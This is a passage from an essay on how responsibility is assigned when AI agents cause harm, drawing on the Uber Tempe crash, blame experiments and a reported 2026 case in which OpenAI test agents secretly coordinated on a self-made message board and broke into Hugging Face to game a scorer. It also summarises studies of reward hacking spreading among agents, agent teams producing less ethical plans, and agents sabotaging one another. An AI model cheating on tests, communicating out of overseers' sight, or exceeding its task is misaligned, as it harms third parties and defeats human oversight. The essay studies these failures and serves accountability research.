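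Companies would have good reason to argue over that choice. A model developer would prefer the rule of blaming whoever should have caught the mistake, and a cloud company would prefer the rule of blaming whoever made it. Both rules also lead to a single culprit, which helps an engineer decide what to repair first but doesn't suit a customer whose data was lost through several companies' mistakes.

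A trace is least helpful for identifying omissions. A complete record of 24 April would contain the agent's search for a token, the command and the deletion, and it might show whether any of Cursor's checks ran. It would not record that Railway's API lacked a 48-hour delay or that PocketOS had no recent backup stored elsewhere. To count either omission as a cause, an investigator has to know what the company could have done, work out what would have happened if it had, and decide whether doing so was the company's job.

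## Who gets blamed in practice

Most people who assign blame never see an execution trace. Prosecutors, customers and journalists work from partial evidence, and the companies involved have reasons to blame one another. Sometimes nobody is blamed, and sometimes most of the blame falls on a person who controlled very little, or on the victim.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described automated systems in which a person with little control takes the blame when the system fails. She called this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside.

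The person who works most closely with the system usually gets blamed. Suppose an agent asks a bookkeeper to approve 200 payments a day, and one of them is wrong. She has a few seconds to check each one and can't see how the agent chose the supplier, but she would probably be blamed because the log shows that she clicked "approve".

Elish's idea is that a person who had little control takes more of the blame than others who had more control. A fatal crash in 2018 fits the part about blame much better than the part about having little control.

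### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing the car with an employee at the wheel to take over if the system failed. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB does not assign fault.

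The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, so it classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and it never predicted that path correctly. It identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any braking, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it couldn't, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

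The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. Nothing blocked her view of Herzberg, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. She had considerable control, since for those few seconds she was the only person who could have stopped the car.

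But Uber had made a lapse like hers more likely. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to the driver, which let it run more cars. Cruise, a General Motors affiliate, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber also filmed its drivers but seldom watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Uber had good evidence that drivers got distracted, because it caught 18 of them breaking its rule against phones between April 2017 and February 2018. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

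Volvo's part in the crash came from a conflict between its components and Uber's. The car came with a factory system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. Volvo had enabled Uber to switch this off whenever the self-driving system was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and there was no rule for which system's commands the brakes should follow. In Volvo's own simulation, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her path and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, engineers from Uber and Volvo solved both problems, which they could presumably have done earlier.

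| Party | Contribution | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Watched her phone instead of the road | Lost her job; prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation |
| Uber | Built the self-driving system, halved the crew and rarely checked on drivers | Arizona suspended its testing; it settled with members of Herzberg's family; prosecutors found no basis for criminal liability |
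| Volvo | Let Uber switch off the factory braking system | No charges, and no recommendation from the NTSB |
| Arizona | Let companies test cars without first reviewing their safety plans | Two recommendations from the NTSB, which cannot force a state to follow them |

Prosecutors charged only the driver. To that extent she served as a crumple zone, even though she deserved some of the blame. The NTSB named her inattention as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgment impaired by drugs.

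Criminal law explains part of the difference. One driver's lapse fits a charge of negligent homicide quite easily, whereas Uber's failings came from many decisions over many months, much like the failings of the company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. The evidence against the driver was also simpler. A camera had filmed her face, while the NTSB took 20 months to publish its findings about Uber's management.

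Uber, however, could do the most to prevent another crash, and it could do so whether or not the driver was convicted. By December 2018, it had put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away. It had also allowed the system to brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe. When Uber simulated the crash with its revised software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and missed Herzberg.

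### What jurors do with the machine's share of the blame

Software cannot be a defendant, so real jurors cannot assign it a share of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigates who is assigned that share instead.

They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The participants first had to pass a test on what counts as legal fault. Each of them then judged two of four invented cases, in all of which the victim had lost $100,000:

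- A fan clones an influencer's voice, and a scammer uses one of the recordings to fake her kidnapping.
- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI's diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI service, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers.
- An agent with the password to a shared server deletes a neighbour's business records to free up space.

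The last case resembles the PocketOS deletion.

The experiment had three rounds. In the first, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI system. In the second, they learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law would convert their percentages into money, and could revise the percentages while an on-screen calculator showed the payments.

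In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. This happened in 97 of the 389 usable judgments, and much more often in the cases of the novel and the deleted records, where the AI itself had contributed to the harm. Three participants happened to give the same answer about the novel in the first round, and then did quite different things with the AI's 15%:

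| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second round, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second round, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second round, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Nguyen and colleagues call it *blame leakage* when some of the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user. If the company should take all of that share, as in participant A's answer, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. But this count includes participant B's answer, which only scaled up the other shares until they added to 100%. If such scaling doesn't count as leakage, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments (27%), excluding two in which the AI had received all the fault.

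The lower figure, about 7% of all the judgments in the study, is fairer because participant B's view of the three parties hadn't changed. Even some of those may be ordinary second thoughts, since no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list.

In all four cases, the same company makes and deploys the AI. Nguyen and colleagues reason that two corporations can settle their shares by contract. This simplifies the experiment, but we can't tell from it whether jurors would move blame from a model developer to the firm that built an agent on its model. The experiment shows blame moving only from the AI to the company, the user and the victim.

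Participants placed a good deal of blame on victims. In the case of the deleted records, the victim had set up the shared server and ignored two emails recommending backups, and participants gave him 41% of the fault on average in the second round.

### Liability cliffs

Under some legal rules, a tiny difference in fault makes a huge difference in how much a party owes, which Nguyen and colleagues call a "liability cliff". Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole loss from any one of the parties at fault. If a user is 99% to blame for a $100,000 loss and has no money, a company that is 1% to blame may have to pay the full amount, though it would pay nothing if it were 0% to blame. A juror who sympathizes with the victim therefore has a reason to find the company slightly at fault, even if it wasn't.

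The experiment tested this cliff and three others. A third of participants learned only rules without a cliff, and the rest learned one rule with a cliff. The table shows the estimated effect of learning that rule on the share of judgments that ended on the side of the cliff that favours the victim.

| Rule | Effect in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A company with any fault may have to pay for everything | +0.6 | −6.4 to 7.5 |
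| A victim with any fault gets nothing | +2.2 | −2.3 to 6.6 |
| A victim with at least 50% of the fault gets nothing | +4.7 | −3.0 to 12.5 |
| A company with at least 51% of the fault may have to pay for everything | +6.8 | −1.3 to 14.9 |

None of the four effects is clearly different from zero. Combined, they give a small shift of 3.9 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 7.6.

Joint and several liability, in the first row, led almost no one to invent fault. Participants who learned this rule had put the company at 0% in 58 judgments, and they raised that figure in only two, both times to 10%. One participant gave no reason, and the other explained, reasonably, that the company could have trained the AI to ask about existing illnesses.

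A few changes at the other thresholds look more deliberate. One participant cut a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to receive compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised a company's fault from 10% to 51% after assuming that it had led the user to think the manuscript was safe, although the case contained no such fact.

Participants did not know whether the user could afford to pay, and courts often keep this from real jurors too. Jurors who guessed that he couldn't might be more tempted to find the company at fault. Joint and several liability also protects victims only when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, not when it shifts to the victims themselves, because their share of the blame reduces the compensation they are owed.

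### Whether people escape punishment by acting through machines

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this with real money. Their 149 participants at a German university each solved ten visual puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would count towards another participant's pay. For 76 of them the delegate was another person, and for 73 it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose pay was at stake could add or subtract up to 40 units (€4) from the decision-maker's earnings, depending on the decision and the result.

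| Whose answers counted | Average reward after success | Average reward after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers, human delegate available | 20.28 | 7.29 |
| Human delegate's answers | 20.94 | 8.26 |
| Own answers, algorithm available | 23.78 | 8.53 |
| Algorithm's answers | 27.00 | 12.96 |

After a failure, people who had relied on the algorithm received 4.43 units more than people who had relied on themselves (p = 0.041). Relying on another person gave no significant advantage. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people avoid punishment.

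The evidence for this is fairly weak. The advantage was worth 44 cents, and the average "punishment" for failure was still a reward. Feier and colleagues compared delegating with not delegating within each group, but did not report a test of whether the algorithm's advantage was larger than the human delegate's. People who relied on the algorithm also received 3.22 units more after a success. That difference was not significant, but it suggests participants may simply have approved of using the algorithm, whatever the result.

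When the delegate was an algorithm, 56% of people delegated, compared with 46% when it was a person, but this difference could easily be chance. People delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. This pattern might change if more people came to believe that delegating to a machine deflects blame.

### Blame for a robot and its commander

An experiment about a war crime had different results. Danaher, who welcomes some responsibility gaps, has described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for a harm even though nobody deserves punishment. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested for this desire in 307 people (103 in the US, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany).

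All participants read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. About half read that the pilot was an experienced human, and the rest that it was an AI system capable of making its own decisions. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the act was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

Participants thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions, but they held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one. The gap was 0.62 standard deviations in the US, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Anything above about 0.8 counts as large. They held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a human, by 0.58, 0.70 and 0.73 standard deviations respectively. The average for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions.

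People partly shifted responsibility from the machine to the general, but they still assigned a surprising amount to the AI. Its average rating for moral responsibility was above the midpoint of the scale in the US and Germany, and close to it in Japan. Most philosophers think it makes no sense to hold an AI morally responsible, and doing so gives companies an opening to encourage people to blame the product.

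Kneer and Christen consider their results consistent with those of Feier and colleagues, because participants held a general who sent an AI less responsible than a human pilot who did the bombing himself. But a general would be blamed less for sending a human pilot than for sending an AI. The human pilot takes most of the responsibility for a war crime, whereas a student who gets a puzzle wrong has done little to be blamed for. Whether delegating to a machine reduces a person's blame may therefore depend on how much blame a human in the machine's place would have received.

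The study collected judgments about wrongness and responsibility but not about whether anyone should be punished, so it measures a desire for retribution only indirectly.

### Who responds after real incidents

Unlike participants in experiments, companies often don't have to answer the question about blame. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025 and 4,743 reports about them, mostly from the news media. Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from the AI's developer or deployer. They had tagged 163 reports, which covered 48 incidents.

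Richards and colleagues read these and found that 97% were not official responses under the editors' definition, which leaves about five. Many described the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. Others quoted companies replying to a journalist or a regulator, often by blaming someone else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of running AI-generated articles by invented authors, its publisher said that a supplier had provided the articles and had assured it that humans wrote them. A hospital system for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, and its developer pointed out that customers could adjust the model.

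The few proper responses promised improvement but explained little. Microsoft published one after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, and the owner of a security robot published another after the robot ran into a toddler. Neither company made clear what it had learned or would do differently.

Knowing who was responsible did not help much in getting a response. In almost 45% of all incidents, one organisation had both developed and deployed the AI, but such incidents made up only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which the developer and deployer were both unknown, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with a response. Responses can come from people other than those responsible. When students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, the tagged responses came from parents, the school, the police and politicians,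 who acted partly because nobody could identify the culprit.

Richards and colleagues found no responses at all in cases where businesses had deployed language models from large technology companies, even though the parties were usually easy to identify. Of their findings, this is the closest to a chain of agents. When there was a substantial response in other cases, a court, a regulator or another organisation was often behind it. Detroit's police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Microsoft wrote a blog post about its chatbot Tay, but when one of its systems harmed another organisation, it opened a formal investigation within a month.

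These percentages may not hold for incidents outside the database, which relies mainly on English-language news and includes many reports submitted by a few prolific editors. The 29% figure represents only 14 of 48 incidents. A missing tag may also mean that nobody submitted the company's statement.

Sometimes the AI agent is the only visible party. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe et al., 2026) examines an incident involving OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. After a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, the agent attacked him. It used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its human operator.

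### From the laboratory to courts, regulators and customers

Participants in these experiments read a short story and choose a number, whereas jurors hear lawyers for each side and must reach a decision together. Two studies of real juries that Nguyen and colleagues cite suggest that this difference matters. In US states where victims who are more than half at fault get nothing, juries are less likely to find a victim that much at fault than juries in states without this rule. Real jurors may therefore respond to liability cliffs more than the mock jurors did, though the states also differ in other ways. The psychologist Valerie Hans found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people.

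Laboratory evidence on the crumple zone is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues describe one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human driver when both made mistakes, but another experiment found greater blame for automated drivers. Feier and colleagues cite work in which people blamed a human who monitors an AI less than a human who works alone. So what happened to the driver in Tempe probably had more to do with the clear evidence against her and the structure of criminal law than with a general habit of blaming the nearest human. Juries also had little part in the outcome, because Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives and the driver pleaded guilty.

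Regulators depend less on intuitions about blame, because they look for someone they can order to change. An experiment about who deserves blame would have predicted their decisions after the Uber crash badly. Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing eight days after the crash, long before investigators had settled its cause. The NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations, and none concerned the driver's punishment.

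Customers and the public can act on very little evidence. Feier and colleagues report that after Herzberg's death, some people in Arizona attacked self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the crash. A business customer can punish a supplier more precisely by leaving it, and doesn't have to prove fault to anyone first. But the customer has to know that the supplier was involved, and it may not know this when agents find one another during a task.

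## When one company runs all the agents

The number of agents in a failure and the number of parties behind them can vary separately. The PocketOS deletion involved one agent and four companies. In July 2026, about 700 agents, all run by OpenAI, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This should be the hardest case so far for assigning responsibility if the problem of many hands depends on how many agents act, but one of the easiest if it depends on how many people and companies can blame one another.

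### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent gets a target program and a known weakness, and must break in using only that weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone, and OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability.

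Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another, and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

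The apparent motive was to cheat on the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the way the task demands. These impossible tasks were included by accident, because such tasks are hard to check. Agents given them looked for other ways to pass. Within hours they could produce the right answer to any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked.

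Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer, and about 60 as mainly motivated by it. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely. The agents behind the attack were trying to get around a check they believed was in place, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set it up, so the cheat would have worked without an attack on anybody.

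Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July. It paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also gave the outside investigators access and published its own account.

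Governments knew which company to question, whereas the rental firms in the PocketOS case would have had to choose between four. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, after a coalition of states wrote to demand transparency. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

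### The hands inside OpenAI

Other parties contributed. The agents exploited a flaw in another company's software and used passwords that strangers had left in public, and fewer agents would have looked for a way to cheat if ExploitGym had contained no impossible tasks. But OpenAI trained the models, built the test environment, started the agents and could stop them. OpenAI can reasonably be held responsible on its own, so this was not a problem of many hands between companies.

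The same question can be asked about the people in the company. OpenAI's report gives a partial answer, by date:

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Traced a security alert to agents that were using an internal service as a message board; advised that the test run did not have to stop |
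| 5–6 July | Incident responders | Found that agents had taken control of that service; shut it down and tightened access |
| 5–6 July | Leaders responsible for detection and response | Did not know about the message board or see how much it mattered |
| 7 July | Staff running the tests | Resumed the cybersecurity tests |

Agents started a new message board on 8 July. They ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use.

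OpenAI as an organisation seems to meet all five conditions for blame. Between them, its staff had seen agents communicate, reach the internet and take over an internal service. The company could have kept the tests switched off for longer, and it had an obvious duty not to let its own experiments attack strangers. It can't easily claim a responsibility gap either, because staff had watched the same kind of behaviour for six weeks, even though nobody could have predicted which company the agents would attack or when. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

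Individual blame is harder to assign. The leaders lacked the facts, and the people who resumed the tests may have thought that the repairs of 5 and 6 July had solved the problem. The responders on 27 June are the most likely to be at fault, because they knew about the message board and could have recommended stopping the run. Whether they did wrong depends on what counted as an emergency under their instructions, and on whether anyone had told them about May. If the instructions covered only human intruders, the responders may have a good excuse, and we would then have to ask whether whoever wrote the instructions was to blame.

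There may be a problem of many hands inside OpenAI, but the public evidence doesn't establish one. Wijk and colleagues could not settle the question because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. Outsiders can't tell whether no individual was responsible or the company has not named the person who was. Thompson would want to know which warning was not passed on and whose job it was to pass it on, since otherwise OpenAI can't tell which job to change.

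This matters much less for Hugging Face than for a chain of companies. A company is responsible for what its staff did collectively, whether or not it can say which of them was at fault. Separate companies can say, sometimes truthfully, that the one that knew wasn't the one that could act, but a single company can't excuse itself by saying this about its teams.

### Seven hundred agents, or one model seven hundred times

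About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model, so their decisions were far from independent, whereas 700 people who join a burglary each make their own decision. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a harmless example of how alike such copies are. When 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their first code branch the same name.

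The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to the number of hands. A disposition that OpenAI could have corrected once, in training, appeared hundreds of times in the attack. Using more copies of a model to check the others may also do little to help, since a copy is likely to approve the same bad idea.

Agents run by the same company do not always share a purpose, though. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. With every model it tested, the copies assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, but in most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or did not end.

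### Bystanders

People often do less when others could act instead. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students heard what sounded like another student having a seizure over an intercom. 85% of those who thought they were the only listener went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Each person feels less duty to help, and less blame for not helping, because others share both.

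Parts of the Hugging Face transcripts look similar. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few limited what they did, but one gave this reason for carrying on: "However task impossible, peers doing it." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them did so. One that found exposed passwords reasoned that reporting them was not its task, and others saw no way to report anything or told the message board instead.

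Although no agent raised the alarm, Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks, and some agreed, to help the others, to experiments that would probably end their own runs.

This case does not show that sharing the duty to warn among many agents made each one less likely to act on it, because there was no comparison group of single agents that came across the same attack with the same means of reporting it. An OpenAI researcher also noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may explain much of their loyalty. Controlled experiments provide firmer evidence.

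### Teams compared with single agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, compared teams of agents with single agents on the same 12 tasks. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client with a business problem, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. Each of these tasks was based on a case in which a US federal agency had penalised a company for solving that problem illegally. In the other two, a software team built either a news recommender or a system that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was easier to do well on the business goal by ignoring misinformation in the news task or missed cases of sepsis in the hospital task.

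A grading model scored the consultancy's proposals against principles adapted from the published document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. For the software, the researchers counted how much misinformation it recommended and how many sepsis cases it missed. In the consultancy tasks, they also asked the single agent to imagine a discussion between the team's roles, so that role-playing alone would not explain any difference between the agent and the team.

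Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap came from refusals, which earn a perfect ethics score and are more common among single agents, but 2.27 points remained when refusals were excluded. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also preferred the single agents' proposals, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

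The gap depends heavily on the model. The table shows how much lower teams' ethics scores were than single agents', on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

With a newer model, the gap nearly closed in two settings but did not shrink in the third. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly even when working alone. All of these models are now old, and it would be a mistake to generalize from the Opus 4.1 results to all teams of agents.

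Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why teams did worse. Managers divided the work, and agents with a narrow job, such as projecting revenue, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Other agents did not reply to those that raised concerns, and then left those agents off the emails. In one software run, an agent that had written a balanced ranking method approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation. Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent assumes ethics is somebody else's responsibility, and they compare this to diffusion of responsibility in psychology.

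That is a reading of the transcripts rather than something the experiment tested. Division of labour could produce the same result without any agent feeling less responsible, because an agent that sees only a revenue table has nothing to object to. The way teams handle refusals could also do it. Suppose that an agent refuses a dubious job half the time, and that a team of four carries on as long as one member is willing. If the four decide independently, the team refuses only one time in 16, though every member is exactly as scrupulous as before. (Copies of one model would not be independent, so the real difference should be smaller.)

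Some of the evidence counts against diffusion of responsibility. The researchers tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and several kinds of hierarchy, and the gap did not depend strongly on the arrangement. If responsibility weakened as more agents shared it, a team of 16 should have behaved noticeably worse than a team of three.

### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the faulty test and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Agents could therefore always act honestly, but doing so meant failing the task.

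Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 for agents in teams that did not read it.

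Team size alone had almost no effect on cheating. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 cheated in teams of 256.

What other agents had done mattered enormously:

- When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated. With only honest work in view, 4% did.
- After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated.
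- In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.
- A warning from an honest agent cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84 when the record did not say whether the cheat had been accepted. Once the record had accepted it, 82% cheated despite the warning.

Even this copying is only partly social. All 84 agents copied a cheat that the record presented as a teammate's work, but 72 of 84 also copied it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. An example of working code and a sign that the system will accept it seem to cause most of the copying. However, in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

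### What neither study isolates

Vaid's experiments separate imitation from team size quite well, and imitation has by far the larger effect. But they don't show that agents are immune to diffusion of responsibility, because the agents shared no responsibility. Each worked on its own copy of the problem and made its own submission. In Darley and Latané's experiment, one phone call would have been enough, so each listener could leave it to the others.

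Shen and colleagues did give agents shared responsibility for a single proposal or program, but they also divided the work and let agents see each other's contributions. This makes the effect of shared responsibility hard to separate from the effects of dividing the work and of agents influencing each other. The other study involves imitation but no shared responsibility.

A cleaner test would give every agent the whole task and the same chance to report a problem that needs reporting only once. It would tell some agents that they were alone and others that 4 or 255 agents had the same information, without showing them what the others did. If reporting fell as the stated number rose, that would be diffusion of responsibility. Vaid's set-up would need only small changes to run this test. So far, there is good evidence that agents copy one another and lose track of the overall task when they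 divide it, but little evidence on whether they behave like bystanders.

The company that runs the agents can respond to each problem differently. It can counter imitation by not marking code "accepted" until it has passed hidden tests, as Vaid recommends. It can counter division of labour by giving one agent the whole plan to judge and the power to stop it. It can counter diffusion by naming one agent whose job is to report.

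### When a group counts as an agent

If hundreds of agents can organise an attack, perhaps the collective itself is the responsible party. The best-known account of when a group can be responsible is by Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011). A group is an agent at all if it has something that works like beliefs, something that works like goals, and the ability to act on both. To be responsible for a choice, it must also meet three requirements:

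- the choice matters morally, so that the group could do right or wrong;
- the group can understand the options and get the evidence it needs to judge them;
- the group has control over which option it takes.

A group that decides by majority vote can end up with inconsistent beliefs. If the three employees in Pettit's example voted on each point and then on the pay cut itself, the firm's judgements would contradict each other. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this is a general problem. No procedure can guarantee consistent group judgements if it allows members any consistent set of opinions, gives them all equal weight, and settles every question in the same way from their opinions on that question alone. A group that wants consistent views must therefore sometimes overrule the majority on some question, and it needs a way to notice when that is necessary.

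List extended the account to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A company has no brain and presumably no feelings, but it can pursue goals and respond to reasons. If that is enough for a company to be an agent, it should be enough for an AI system. List tentatively concludes that an AI system could be responsible in the way a company is if it can make moral judgements and act on them. Most systems are not built to do this, so he suggests that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they have this ability or if somebody has taken on the liability.

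The table applies the account to OpenAI, to the agents on its message board, and to an open network where different companies' agents find one another through a standard such as Agent2Agent.

| | OpenAI | The agents on the message board | An open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and consistent views as a group | Yes, through its managers and its procedures | Partly; shared projects, but each agent also had its own task | No |
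| Ability to judge right and wrong as a group | Yes | Slight | No, though single members may have it |
| Control over what the group does | Yes | Partly, for as long as OpenAI kept them running | No |

The middle column is the doubtful one. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a "sprawling hierarchy" with a boss and its own management rules. A leading coordinator had inherited the work of the agent that started the board, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent only about 10% of the assignments while it was active. Agents announced plans, asked others to hold off and allowed time for a veto, though one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before going ahead.

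The agents sometimes vetoed proposals on moral grounds. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another replied that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The group could therefore make a moral judgement and act on it, even during an attack that many of its members recognised as wrong. That is perhaps enough to call it a crude group agent, but it could hardly answer for what it did, because most of its members had stopped running within days.

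Even if the group of agents were itself responsible, its owner would be no less responsible. A company remains responsible for a subsidiary it set up carelessly, and OpenAI had not even set up this group on purpose.

The reason an open network fails is simpler. Nothing makes its members' goals or beliefs fit together. But that could change quickly. The agents on OpenAI's message board went from a first request for help to shared projects and division of labour in less than a day, though nobody had designed them to.

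### Treating a collective of agents like a firm

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that very general abilities may first appear in a group of specialised agents rather than in one powerful model, so safety work should cover the group as well as its members. They propose confining agents to controlled markets with audits, reputations and human oversight. They also suggest that corporate law, which already treats many people as one legal actor, could be a model for holding a group of agents accountable.

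The experiments support the premise. Shen and colleagues found that alignment "does not compose by default", so testing each agent alone would miss the problem, and Vaid's agents cheated far more often after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. The analogy with corporate law is more difficult, because that law serves several purposes. It gives the victim a named party to sue, keeps a fund from which the firm can pay, makes certain people responsible for running the firm, and limits what the owners can lose.

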